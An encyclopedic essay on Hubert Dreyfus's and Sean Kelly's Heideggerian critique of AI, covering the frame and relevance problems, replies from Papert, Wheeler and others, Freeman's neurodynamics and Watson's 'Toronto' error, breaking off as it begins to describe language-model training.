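# Sean Dorrance Kelly and Hubert Dreyfus's Heideggerian critique of artificial intelligence

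## Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI, and how Kelly came to it

The Heideggerian critique of artificial intelligence is a family of philosophical arguments about what people have and computer programs lack. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began publishing them in 1965, and his student Sean Dorrance Kelly later took them up, at first with him and then alone. Both philosophers argue that people act intelligently because they have bodies, skills and a stake in how things go, and that they never put most of this know-how into words. The critique is named after Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose *Being and Time* (1927) starts from people using tools rather than from a mind contemplating objects.

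Dreyfus studied physics at Harvard before he turned to philosophy. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s and then, according to Prospect's *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)* (2017), for nearly fifty years at the University of California, Berkeley. Kelly has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science and a master's in cognitive and linguistic sciences, both from Brown University, and a Berkeley doctorate in philosophy (1998). He has taught at Harvard since 2006 and is now Dean of Arts and Humanities there, according to Harvard University's *Sean Kelly*. In 2011 Dreyfus and Kelly published *All Things Shining*, a bestseller on finding meaning in a secular age through the Western classics, and applied their critique of AI to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.

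### What symbolic AI took for granted

Dreyfus took up the subject because students from MIT's AI laboratory provoked him. He recalled in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that those in his Heidegger course told him philosophers had sat in armchairs for two thousand years without understanding intelligence, and that the laboratory was now succeeding. In 1963 he was invited to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked on computers. He concluded that they had solved specific kinds of problem but learned nothing about intelligence itself. RAND released his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections, according to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001).

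Newell and Simon practised what people now call symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit symbols and applies rules to them. The philosopher John Haugeland later named it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Each symbol is a representation, an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the program uses to decide what to do. Their General Problem Solver of 1957 compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. They illustrated the method with a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop. From such work they drew the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system manipulating symbols by formal rules has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent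 action. If these means are necessary for intelligence, the human brain must also be such a system. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart discuss the hypothesis in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*.

By the late 1960s progress had slowed and the confidence had not. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the confidence to four assumptions:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete operations, by some equivalent of on/off switches.
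2. The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. The epistemological assumption is that one can formalise all knowledge, so that logical relations can express whatever anyone understands.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts, each logically independent of all the others.

The biological assumption is a matter for neurophysiologists, and Dreyfus thought they had already given it up. Even if true, it would have done little to support symbolic AI, since a brain made of switches could still be a randomly wired network with no program of rules. The other three assumptions are philosophical and depend on one another. A researcher can drop the psychological assumption and keep the epistemological one, as Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's laboratory, in effect did. He needed rules that would reproduce intelligent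 behaviour, however people produce it. But both assumptions usually depend on the ontological one, as Brey points out. Rules that hold in every context need elements that stay the same in every context. The case for symbolic AI therefore depends heavily on whether the everyday world can be divided into independent facts.

### The hammer and its label

In his best-known example, Heidegger argues that a carpenter at work encounters a hammer as something to hammer with, rather than as an object of a certain weight and shape. He calls equipment encountered this way ready-to-hand. The hammer becomes a thing with properties only when the carpenter stops to inspect it. Dreyfus makes the same point with a blind man's cane. The man notices how heavy and smooth the cane is when he runs his hand along it, but when he taps his way down the street he notices what the cane touches.

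Dreyfus uses the term "skilled coping" for acting well in a familiar situation without deliberating or consulting rules. Skilled coping depends on background understanding, the mostly unstated familiarity with the world that allows particular things to make sense. A carpenter, for example, knows roughly how nails behave and what a wall is for, but would struggle to list everything this understanding includes.

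For Dreyfus, what makes something a hammer is its relation to nails and other equipment, the point of building anything, and the skill of the swing. A programmer who stores the hammer's weight, its length and the entry "function: hammering" leaves these out. The programmer can add records for nails and for building, but each record is another fact, and the program has to know when to use it. The entry "function: hammering" does not settle whether to hammer now, when the board is thin and a baby is asleep next door. Adding records therefore gives the program more facts and makes it harder to choose among them.

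The description of the carpenter reports only what hammering is like for the person doing it, so he might still be following rules without noticing. Dreyfus answered that this is either an empirical claim, for which he saw no evidence, or a prejudice that all orderly behaviour must have rules behind it. He also sketched an alternative in which someone who touches an object while waving a hand about at random can then reach it again by repeating whatever worked, without using geometry. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle whether there are hidden rules. His argument about relevance is stronger, because it also applies to an engineer who has no interest in how people do things.

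### Which facts matter

Dreyfus grants that a machine betting on a horse race might do fairly well, possibly better than the average handicapper, using only the racing form's data on each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. But races are occasionally decided by other facts, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. Human bettors miss many of these facts, but they can see that the quarrel matters if they hear of it.

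To match them, the machine would need to know some veterinary medicine and something about how people behave after a row with an employer. It would then have to find the right item in a vast store of facts. Tagging each item with its uses would not always help, as the philosopher Charles Taylor shows in an elaboration of the example that Dreyfus prints. Suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. The store may well contain the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody entering that fact would have tagged it "horse racing", since it bears on indefinitely many activities. Searching by topic also fails, because a program that follows up "jockey", "man" and "horse" will retrieve facts about centaurs. Checking every fact for its effect on the race would work in principle, but the program would never finish.

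A program that considers every fact will therefore not finish, while one whose programmer rules some facts out beforehand will sometimes miss what a person with the same information would catch. Chess avoids this dilemma because its rules fix what can matter to a move. The weight of the pieces never matters to a move, although it may matter a good deal to someone who manufactures chess sets. Relevance depends on what one is doing, and no list can fix in advance what is relevant to everything one might do. The problem of finding which of countless facts bear on the present situation is called the relevance problem.

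In Taylor's account, a human bettor who wants to pick a winner already sees the race as a hard effort that can go wrong, so dangers stand out. The bettor notices the report of a death but not the news that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher. This is a plausible description, but it explains little, because "stands out" comes close to just naming the ability in question, and Dreyfus was content to leave the physical side to neurophysiology.

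The frame problem is a more specific form of the relevance problem that arises when the world changes. A program that stores a representation of the current state of the world must then determine which facts it might have to update and which it can assume have stayed the same. If the stable replaces a horse's jockey an hour before the start, the odds will probably move and the horse's age will not, but whether the horse will still lead from the front may depend on the new rider. Rechecking every stored fact brings back the endless check, but to recheck only the relevant facts, the program must first determine which those are.

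Minsky's proposed remedy was a structure he also called a frame, though in a different sense of the word. It describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, by its essential features and by default values for the rest, so that the program need consider only what normally matters in that situation. Dreyfus replied that a set of frames is not itself in any situation. To find the relevant facts, the program needs the right frame, and to choose that frame, it must recognise what situation it is in. It can do so only from the features of the scene that bear on the question, but picking out those features takes another frame, which must be chosen in the same way, and so on. Dreyfus's 1972 book gives an earlier version of the regress, using the example of a knife, which may belong to a meal, an operation or a fight. The cues a program would use to identify the situation are themselves open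 to several readings.

Dreyfus considered two things that could each stop the regress. First, some cue might mean the same thing in every context, as a red spot signals mating to a stickleback, but he thought human life offers no such cues. Second, the programmer might write out the broadest context by hand, but would then have to spell out everything that people take for granted. Neither objection is a point of logic, and both leave open the possibility that a program could identify the situation by weighing many unreliable cues together, without a frame to direct its search. The regress is a strong argument against programs that choose their context by explicit rule, but it is not a proof about computers in general.

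The programs of the 1960s did fit the diagnosis. Ross Quillian's program for storing word meanings, which Dreyfus considered the most interesting of its generation, held definitions of 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated its contents at a few hundred facts, thought that great intelligence would take a million, and admitted that the programs of the day would bog down as their files grew. Researchers retreated to "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which the designer had decided beforehand what could matter, and nobody managed to extend these to common sense. (Dreyfus later brought a similar charge against a new kind of robot built at MIT, and against a program for playing a computer game that did take its inspiration from Heidegger.)

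### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who ran the MIT laboratory with Minsky, wrote the fullest reply from the AI side four years before the book appeared. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is an angry response to the RAND report and a 1967 article. Papert accuses Dreyfus of taking the most obvious method for a task, seeing that it would fail, and concluding that no method could succeed. In Papert's example, Dreyfus wrote as if a program could find an item in a long list only by checking the items one by one, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the time this would take.

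That objection also bears on the racing bet, because the check that never finishes goes through one fact after another. But it does not solve the problem the bet raises. Even a faster search needs something to specify what to search for, and that was the difficulty in the case of the jockey's mother.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers, an objection that has held up better than any other in the memo. Even if the failures of the 1960s showed that certain tasks were beyond the machines of that decade, Papert argued, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still manage them. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation allowed "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

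Papert considered introspection irrelevant. He argued that engineers learn nothing from the fact that chess players do not feel themselves computing, just as people looking at a clear blue sky see no trace of the separate cells in their retinas. He also warned readers not to confuse the question of whether a mechanical chess champion is feasible with whether it would have an inner life like ours, and noted that Dreyfus was mainly asking about feasibility. Papert was scathing about the charge of stagnation, saying that Dreyfus relied on old papers and treated a game that an unfinished program lost to a child in 1960 as the latest news in computer chess. Meanwhile, a chess program had beaten Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus conceded the defeat in 1972, describing himself as a rank amateur.

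### What held up, and what he was attacking

Dreyfus was right to doubt the timetable for AI. Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Fourteen years later, the best chess program played no better than a class C amateur, and no computer had discovered and proved such a theorem. Dreyfus was also right that the General Problem Solver was a dead end, which Newell acknowledged in 1967, and that a few million hand-entered facts would not give a computer common sense.

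His own forecasts did much worse. He called further significant progress "extremely unlikely". He expected chess programs to stay stuck because they lacked a master's sense of where on the board to look, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through positions at enormous speed. Symbolic methods, running on the bigger machines that Papert had asked about, had succeeded where he had expected them to fail. In the 1972 book he also sorted intelligent activity into four classes and called one of them wholly intractable for digital computers. That class includes translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, and he listed "None" as the kind of program that could handle it. Computers now do both routinely, and they prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Most of these later successes came from programs that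 learn from examples, so they count against his verdict on digital computers but not against his diagnosis of symbolic AI.

Dreyfus directed the book at a research programme, the "current attempt" to give computers a fully formed adult intelligence, which he called Athene-like, after the goddess who sprang full-grown from the head of Zeus. He left open whether a computer might start out like a child and learn, though he doubted it. He did not think machine intelligence was impossible in principle, since he saw no reason why one could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. But he also made a more sweeping claim in the book, that human needs stay indeterminate until something satisfies them and that a machine with only determinate states therefore cannot simulate them. Papert had already identified the weakness in this kind of reasoning,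 which is that a definite symbol can stand for something undetermined, as x stands for an unknown number in an equation.

Artificial neural networks were a rival to symbolic AI from the start. In 1956 Frank Rosenblatt trained his perceptron, a simple network of this kind, to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. By 1970 research on neural networks had almost died out. Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute this partly to a book in which Minsky and Papert proved the limits of single-layer networks and gave the impression that adding layers would not help.

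Kelly came from that other tradition. His 1989 master's thesis at Brown was on computation in multi-layered neural networks, and he had proved several theorems about such networks before he finished college, according to the Harvard Gazette's *I want to know what it is to be a human being* (2007). He went to Berkeley to study logic, found it unsatisfying, and after about three years moved to philosophy, where he became Dreyfus's student. In 2000 he published a paper with Donald Borrett and Hon Kwan that brought together neural networks, brain function and phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. A trained network does not look through a list of facts, so the argument from the racing bet, in its 1972 form, did not apply to the machines Kelly knew best.

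## Why Dreyfus thought AI inspired by Heidegger also failed

In March 1986, several graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory invited Dreyfus to give a talk, which he titled "Why AI Researchers should study *Being and Time*". Some researchers there were already giving up the internal models he had attacked for twenty years. Over the next two decades, a small body of work appeared that its makers or admirers called Heideggerian, but Dreyfus thought most of it had failed too.

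Dreyfus gave his reasons in "Why Heideggerian AI Failed", a 2006 prize lecture that he published the next year in two versions of different lengths, in the journals *Artificial Intelligence* and *Philosophical Psychology*. The shorter version reviews *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in which the philosopher Michael Wheeler announced that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging. Dreyfus argues by elimination. He agrees with Wheeler that the frame problem is the simplest test of any approach to AI, finds that three approaches either avoid the problem or fail to solve it, and puts his hopes in a fourth, the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. But an argument by elimination needs a complete list of options, and the failure of three approaches does not rule out the many that nobody had yet tried.

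Logicians had solved a narrow version of the frame problem by then. A program that reasons in formal logic needs rules for what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, so M possible actions and N properties require M × N rules. In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay credits Murray Shanahan with a workable way for a program to assume that things stay as they are unless a rule specifies a change. But Dreyfus meant the wider frame problem, in which the engineer must still foresee what each action will change and the program must still find the rules relevant to its situation.

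### Robots without maps and a game without objects

In the year of the MIT talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a paper criticising robots that plan their movements from an internal model. Such a robot records where things are and works out a route, but its record is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair. Brooks's robots kept no record and instead checked their sensors continually and reacted to what they detected. Brooks said his robot could handle the frame problem because it had no description of the world to keep up to date. He denied taking the idea from Heidegger, though he said Dreyfus was right about the importance of the body.

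Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but he noted that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do, and that Brooks had put off the question of learning. Brooks had settled what was relevant when he chose the sensors and the reactions. A robot that always turns away from walls therefore never has to work out whether a wall matters, and it cannot discover that it should now head for one.

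Brooks had proposed to start with insect-level intelligence and work upwards, but he and the philosopher Daniel Dennett soon embarked on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, handle objects and look after itself. By Dreyfus's account, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had been progressing on every goal, but more slowly than expected because it lacked graduate students. Dreyfus saw this as a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. His brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The warning is sensible, but Dreyfus offers no evidence about why Cog stalled.

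Philip Agre and David Chapman openly drew on Heidegger. Their program, Pengi, played a computer game called Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. A conventional program would label each block and track its position. Pengi used what Agre called deictic representations, which pick out whatever currently fills a certain role for the player, such as "the block near enough to kick". When a different block fills that role, the program treats it the same way.

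Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than he himself had in 1986. Dreyfus had taken the term to mean a class of objects, equipment, whereas Agre saw that it concerns what something is for at the moment of use. A hammer lying in a drawer is not ready-to-hand. Heidegger said in a 1925 lecture course that people first encounter a "for writing" or a "for sitting", rather than a desk or a chair. Someone absorbed in leaving a room doesn't experience the door as a door and just goes out. Dreyfus calls the felt pull of a situation towards a particular action a solicitation.

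Where a person feels drawn to respond, which Dreyfus called a solicitation, Pengi had a rule that dictated its response when a block with a certain role came close. Lacking that feeling need not make a program play worse. Dreyfus also complained that Pengi learned nothing and that its makers had worked out in advance everything that could matter in the game. This second complaint is more important for what a machine can do. He called the work a dead end, but noted that Agre had never claimed to be on the way to building a human being.

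### Representations made for action

Wheeler agreed that skilled action doesn't depend on a detailed inner picture of the world. But he wanted to keep what he called action-oriented representations, which describe the surroundings only in terms of what the agent might do there. One example in *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler 2008) is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and two colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light without bumping into anything.

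The robot's main visual system, based on the fly's compound eye, detects only motion, so the robot is blind when it stands still. When it moves, the objects around it shift across its field of view, and it uses these shifts to build a temporary map of obstacles with itself at the centre. It combines that map with the direction of the light, chooses the heading closest to the light that avoids every obstacle, moves, and repeats the process. It never calculates the shape or absolute position of anything, and its map represents obstacles only as directions to avoid.

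Dreyfus replied that a creature with many such representations must find the currently relevant ones and track how their relevance changes, and that this is the frame problem again. This objection doesn't apply to Franceschini's robot, because a machine with a single job never has to choose among its representations. Dreyfus also complained, fairly, that Wheeler, who had proposed the frame problem as the test, ends his book by asking readers to trust his "informed intuitions" that the approach will pass.

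### The rabbit's nose

Dreyfus's own account begins with the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this account, as people get to know a city, it comes to look different to them, so that a corner that once looked like any other now looks like the place to turn. They don't build up a store of facts about the city. When a situation doesn't call for one clear response, or the response turns out badly, the learner begins to make finer distinctions among such situations, and each then calls for a more fitting response. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between a person and the perceived world the intentional arc.

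A tendency to seek a better grip on things keeps the loop going. For example, a gallery visitor steps back from a large painting until it comes into view. The visitor doesn't need to know the right distance beforehand, only to sense that the current one is too close. Dreyfus compares this sense of being off to a radio beacon that gives a pilot no signal while the plane is on course and a stronger signal the further it strays.

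In 1972 Dreyfus was content to leave the physical explanation of such abilities to neurophysiology. By 2007 he thought Freeman had supplied one. Freeman had spent years recording from the brains of alert, moving rabbits, and he proposed a model of how they learn. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Finding it strengthens the connections between neurons that fired together in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. When the rabbit is next hungry and meets a similar smell, the entire bulb becomes chaotically active and then settles into a pattern. Freeman calls this pattern an attractor, and the set of states from which the bulb will settle into it a basin of attraction. The bulb settles much as a ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. An experienced rabbit has a landscape of basins, one for each class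 of smell it has learned.

The smell's only role is to select a basin. The resulting pattern of brain activity reflects what carrots have meant to this rabbit in the past, and it directly readies the animal to eat the carrot or carry it off. If that action goes badly, the brain switches to another attractor. Whenever the rabbit learns a new smell that matters to it, all the other patterns change too. Freeman contrasts this with computer memory, where a new item is stored separately and leaves the old ones unchanged. His account appealed to Dreyfus because the rabbit's whole past shapes its response to the next smell, without its brain having to search for the relevant part.

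Freeman also held that the attractors do not represent anything. His evidence, as Salay reports it, was that the pattern for a given odour lasted only a few days, even under fixed conditions, and that he could not match it with either the odour or the pulses from the receptors. These findings count against a fixed code for carrots, but the pattern might still stand for something else. A brain state that varies with what a smell means to the rabbit, and that guides what the rabbit does next, could well represent food within reach.

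Dreyfus acknowledged that Freeman did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections turn into attractors. To explain how the rabbit gets from smelling the carrot to eating it, Dreyfus also had to add temporal difference reinforcement learning, a machine learning method in which a system learns to estimate the reward it can expect and changes course when the estimate drops. He insisted that the animal needs no picture of its goal. But an estimate of future reward is also an internal state that stands for something and helps to decide what to do, so Dreyfus seems to have reintroduced a representation.

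Freeman ran his model on a digital computer, which Dreyfus accepted as a legitimate way to test it. "Time will tell", he wrote, whether such a program could produce intelligent behaviour. The AI systems that have since learned to write software and prove theorems do not derive from Freeman's model. They are neural networks trained on enormous bodies of data, and the one thing they clearly share with it is that new learning alters connections on which old learning also depends. Their success doesn't refute Freeman's account of rabbits, but it leaves the case for his model as a route to AI about where it was in 2007. The model shows how a physical system might be shaped by its past without keeping a searchable store of it. The remark Dreyfus's brother made about the monkey could be applied to this model too, since, as Dreyfus acknowledged, it is still very far from a person who sees why a jockey's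 quarrel matters.

### The warm classroom and the back of the house

Dreyfus uses the example of a classroom to explain why he thinks the frame problem doesn't arise for people. A teacher learns to ignore most of what is in the room, such as chalk dust in the corners and marks on the desks, but pays attention to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher is drawn to open the windows. The teacher takes for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". When something changes, the teacher responds only if that kind of change has mattered before, and treats everything else as unchanged, except for things that familiarity with classrooms suggests may need checking.

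The final clause matters most, because the programs of the 1960s lacked exactly this knowledge of what may need checking. Dreyfus answers that long experience has already shaped how the room looks to the teacher, and he suggests Freeman's landscape as a way a brain could manage this. That answer applies to a familiar room, but Dreyfus saw that the problem returns when something outside the present activity becomes relevant to it, and here he drew on Kelly.

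Kelly had been working on the puzzle of how people perceive whole objects. In *Husserl and Phenomenology*, Kelly (2002) points out that someone looking at a coffee mug receives light only from its near side, yet sees a whole mug and not a mug-shaped façade. The unseen sides must somehow be part of the experience. Dreyfus cites the answer that Kelly (2004) developed in *Seeing Things in Merleau-Ponty*. Matherne explains it in detail in *Merleau-Ponty on Style as the Key to Perceptual Presence and Constancy*. On Kelly's view, people perceive things against a norm that they sense but can't put into words. A book in patchy light still looks red all over because the reader senses how the book's present look differs from how it would look in the best light.

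Kelly, following Merleau-Ponty, calls the norm for seeing a whole object the "view from everywhere". For a lamp whose back faces the fireplace, this view combines what could be seen of it from the fireplace, the walls and the table. No one can have this view, but people feel their own view fall short of it, and their bodies are ready to deal with the sides they can't see.

Kelly presented part of this as what Merleau-Ponty should have said. Matherne objects that the passage Kelly relied on probably describes a position Merleau-Ponty rejected, since Merleau-Ponty says elsewhere that a thing must always have hidden sides. If she is right, Kelly misread Merleau-Ponty, but Dreyfus can still use the idea, because his argument only requires that Kelly describe the experience correctly.

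Dreyfus writes that a person facing the front of a house is "already being summoned (not just prepared)" to go round to the back. The word "summons" comes from Merleau-Ponty. Kelly, as Matherne quotes him, describes how people relate to the hidden side as a "kind of bodily readiness". This sounds more like being prepared, although Kelly also holds that perceivers feel drawn towards a better view. The difference matters to Dreyfus's argument because a person may be ready for many things at once, and only a pull towards one of them would pick out what is relevant.

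Dreyfus then extends the idea from objects to situations. Just as a house has a back, a situation has other situations on its margins, and those that have proved relevant before draw the person's attention. A teacher in the middle of a proof can therefore respond to a commotion in the corridor. Freeman's model offers a possible mechanism. In the model, the rabbit's whole landscape collapses and forms again with each sniff, so the animal doesn't get stuck in one basin. Dreyfus supposes that something similar happens each time human attention shifts, though Freeman's work on rabbits provides no direct evidence of this.

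The extension also has difficulty with new cases. The summons comes from situations that have mattered in the past, but the bettor who hears that a jockey's mother has died may never have met a bereaved jockey. Dreyfus could answer that the bettor is familiar with grief and with racing, and is summoned by both at once. But the account doesn't explain how two familiar things combine in a new case, which is the hard part of the relevance problem. Dreyfus nonetheless concluded that people's ability to connect anything with anything "no longer seems a mystery".

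### Whether representations are to blame

In his 2008 reply, Wheeler divided the frame problem into two parts. A creature must act suitably within a context, and it must also cope with an open-ended supply of new contexts. He argued that simple machinery can handle the first part, and illustrated this with Barbara Webb's robot model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The eardrum nearer to a singing male vibrates more strongly, and the female moves towards that side. Two neurons link her ears to her movements, and their timing fits the rhythm of her own species' song. A sound with the wrong rhythm doesn't move her in the right way, so she never has to decide whether a sound is relevant.

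Wheeler then returned to Franceschini's light-seeking robot, which also has its context built in and yet uses maps. If that is right, the frame problem doesn't arise from representations as such, but from those that start out neutral between contexts and need something further to make them relevant. Wheeler's argument is stronger here. Dreyfus says that all representational states are "part of the problem", but he supports this mostly by saying that every attempt to use them has "so far proved to be a dead end".

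Wheeler acknowledged that the cricket doesn't help explain how to deal with new contexts, and Dreyfus's complaint about Brooks applies fully to it. For that, Wheeler looked to systems whose parts continually change one another's roles. His example was the GasNet, an artificial neural network in which simulated gases spread between neurons and alter how they respond. GasNets had controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, but he called the evidence "far from decisive". He thought Freeman's rabbit brain was probably a system of the same kind, and he agreed with Dreyfus that it worked without representations. Wheeler thought they still disagreed about how people cope within a familiar context. He took Dreyfus to want such systems to explain that too, whereas Wheeler considered special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's equally basic.

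Salay argues that Dreyfus's regress argument does not rule out all representations. A driver knows that a red light means stop, but must ignore it when a police officer waves the traffic through. A program that stores "red means stop" as an isolated fact needs another rule for when the first applies, which leads to the same regress as Minsky's frames. Salay accepts that this regress defeats systems whose meanings do not come from their own dealings with the world. But to rule out representations altogether, Dreyfus would also have to show that no state can both represent something and arise from such dealings, and he never does. Salay adds that thinking might use representations even if it grew out of activity that does not, just as dancing can follow a piece of music although movement in general need not. Dreyfus could accept this, since he grants that people use representations when they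 stop to solve a problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "representation" covers. Rolf Pfeifer, one of the researchers Salay cites, counts the connection strengths of a neural network as representations when they are taken together with the system's body and its interactions with its surroundings. Freeman's attractors would probably also qualify under so broad a definition. Kelly was comfortable with the term. In his 2002 essay, he reports Merleau-Ponty's view that skilled bodily activities such as grasping do "represent the world", but in a way that depends so closely on the situation that stepping back to reflect changes what they represent.

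### A body like ours

Dreyfus thought that even if Freeman's model were right, a computer running it would have no needs of its own. A rabbit's attractors form around what satisfies its needs, such as a carrot when it is hungry, but a program doesn't get hungry. Dreyfus argued that to make the program sensitive to what is significant for people, its makers would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. Without one, he said, the project "can't get off the ground". In 1972 he had allowed that an artificial embodied agent was possible in principle, but he now thought that computers containing such detailed models had no chance of being built.

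The argument is persuasive for a creature that learns only from its own successes and failures, because nothing would count as a success if the creature had no needs. It is weaker as a claim about what any machine must have to act intelligently among people. The machine may only need to recognize what matters to people, even if nothing matters to the machine itself. A vet can learn what is bad for horses without being a horse, although vets and horses both feel hunger and pain. Dreyfus did not consider whether a program might learn what matters to people from the vast amount they have written, as language models do.

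Dreyfus also demands a cultural background that his own account doesn't cover. In a note he says he is dealing only with the kind of significance people share with animals. He sets aside the uniquely human kind, which Heidegger attributes to beings defined by the stand they take on their own existence. Yet his list of what makes things significant for people includes their "personal and cultural self-interpretation". Freeman's model of a rabbit doesn't show how a brain, or a program, would acquire such a self-interpretation.

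## Kelly and Dreyfus on Watson: does judging relevance require caring?

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Stanley Fish argued in the New York Times that Watson came nowhere near human thinking, drawing on Dreyfus's arguments from 1972. Some readers objected that AI no longer worked the way Dreyfus had described, so Fish and his editors asked Dreyfus and Kelly to reply. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) agreed with these readers that the old arguments had no force against the newer methods.

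They also granted that explicit rules work well when a task is narrow enough. Dozens of computers had already solved checkers, for example, after spending years mapping its 500 billion billion possible positions. They thought Brooks's robots might be a step in the right direction, although such robots tended not to register the social moods that, in Kelly and Dreyfus's view, make things matter to people. But Watson had no useful bodily contact with the world and relied more on statistical learning than on rules, so Kelly and Dreyfus needed a new argument, which they based on Watson's most famous mistake.

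### The Toronto error

On the second day, under the category "U.S. Cities", the contestants had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. Jennings and Rutter answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, which is in Canada.

David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, said that several things had gone wrong, and Kelly and Dreyfus concentrate on one of them. In training, Watson had learned that the answer to a clue often doesn't match its category. A clue under "U.S. Cities" might, for example, be that Rochester, New York, grew because of its location on "this". The answer is the Erie Canal, which is not a city. Watson therefore treated a mismatch as only weak evidence against an answer, which helps with clues like this one but also contributed to its answering "Toronto" when the clue asked for a U.S.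 city.

Other mistakes in the match fit this diagnosis. The New Atlantis (2011) listed more than a dozen, including one in the category "Name the Decade", where none of Watson's three best candidates was a decade. According to a reader's comment under the article, IBM claimed that Watson gets the airport clue right if the clue itself includes the words "US city". If that is correct, Watson had the information it needed but gave it too little weight because of where it appeared. Watson also repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because its designers had not fed it the other players' answers. That mistake is closer to Dreyfus's complaint about Pengi, whose makers had decided in advance what could matter.

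### From frequency to mattering

A person sees at once that the mismatch is harmless for the Erie Canal but rules out Toronto. The general frequency of mismatches is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Kelly and Dreyfus conclude that past frequency is no guide to relevance. People, they say, can tell what is relevant because things matter to them. They call relevance and mattering "two sides of the same coin", and quote Haugeland's remark that computers "just don't give a damn". In their view, matching without any sense of relevance or mattering is barely a kind of intelligence.

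The conclusion about frequency goes too far, because Watson's mistake shows only that one frequency was too crude. Suppose that in 100 past clues from categories naming a kind of place, 30 answers didn't fit the category. A program that learns only this figure will treat a mismatch as mild evidence against an answer. But suppose that 50 of those clues described the answer itself, as the airport clue did, and only one of their answers didn't fit. The other 50 clues asked for something connected with a place, as the Rochester clue did, and 29 of their answers didn't fit. A program that learned these two figures separately would reject Toronto and accept the Erie Canal, still using only past frequencies.

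Kelly and Dreyfus could answer that someone has to notice that this is the right way to divide the clues, since most ways, such as sorting them by length or by the first letter of the answer, would be useless. That reply is fair, and it brings back the relevance problem. But it concerns how a program could find the useful distinctions, and a program might do that by learning.

The step from relevance to mattering is weaker because it conflates two claims. The first, that relevance depends on somebody's purposes, is plausible, as Dreyfus's examples of chess and the racing bet suggest. The second is that only a being with purposes of its own can tell what is relevant. Kelly and Dreyfus need this claim, but they assert it more than they argue for it.

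The quiz is also a poor example for them. They themselves say that winning is the only thing that could matter in trivia games or chess, and that the programmers have built this goal in. So when Watson answered Toronto, it already had a fixed standard of what mattered but lacked a good way of applying it. Someone half-watching at home who doesn't care who wins would still know that Toronto is wrong. Kelly and Dreyfus could reply that this viewer cares about other things, and that a creature who cared about nothing wouldn't notice anything. That may be true, but the Toronto error isn't evidence for it.

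Haugeland had an argument behind his remark, which Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) traces to a 1979 essay on understanding natural language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains that for Haugeland a computer has no sense of self that an experience could enlarge or diminish. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like. A translator putting an embarrassing story into German has to see what was embarrassing about it. Lemelin's *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this to language models and argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible.

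Haugeland's argument is better than the one from Watson's Toronto answer because it identifies a task that seems to need feeling. But language models now translate such stories too. Either they have learned enough about embarrassment from human writing, or a good translation requires less than Haugeland supposed. A defender can still say that the model does not understand what it has translated, but that objection no longer identifies a task that a machine can't do.

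### How a language model weighs its context

A language model learns by predicting text. Given text split into tokens (words or parts of words), it estimates how likely each possible next token is. When it predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its replies.

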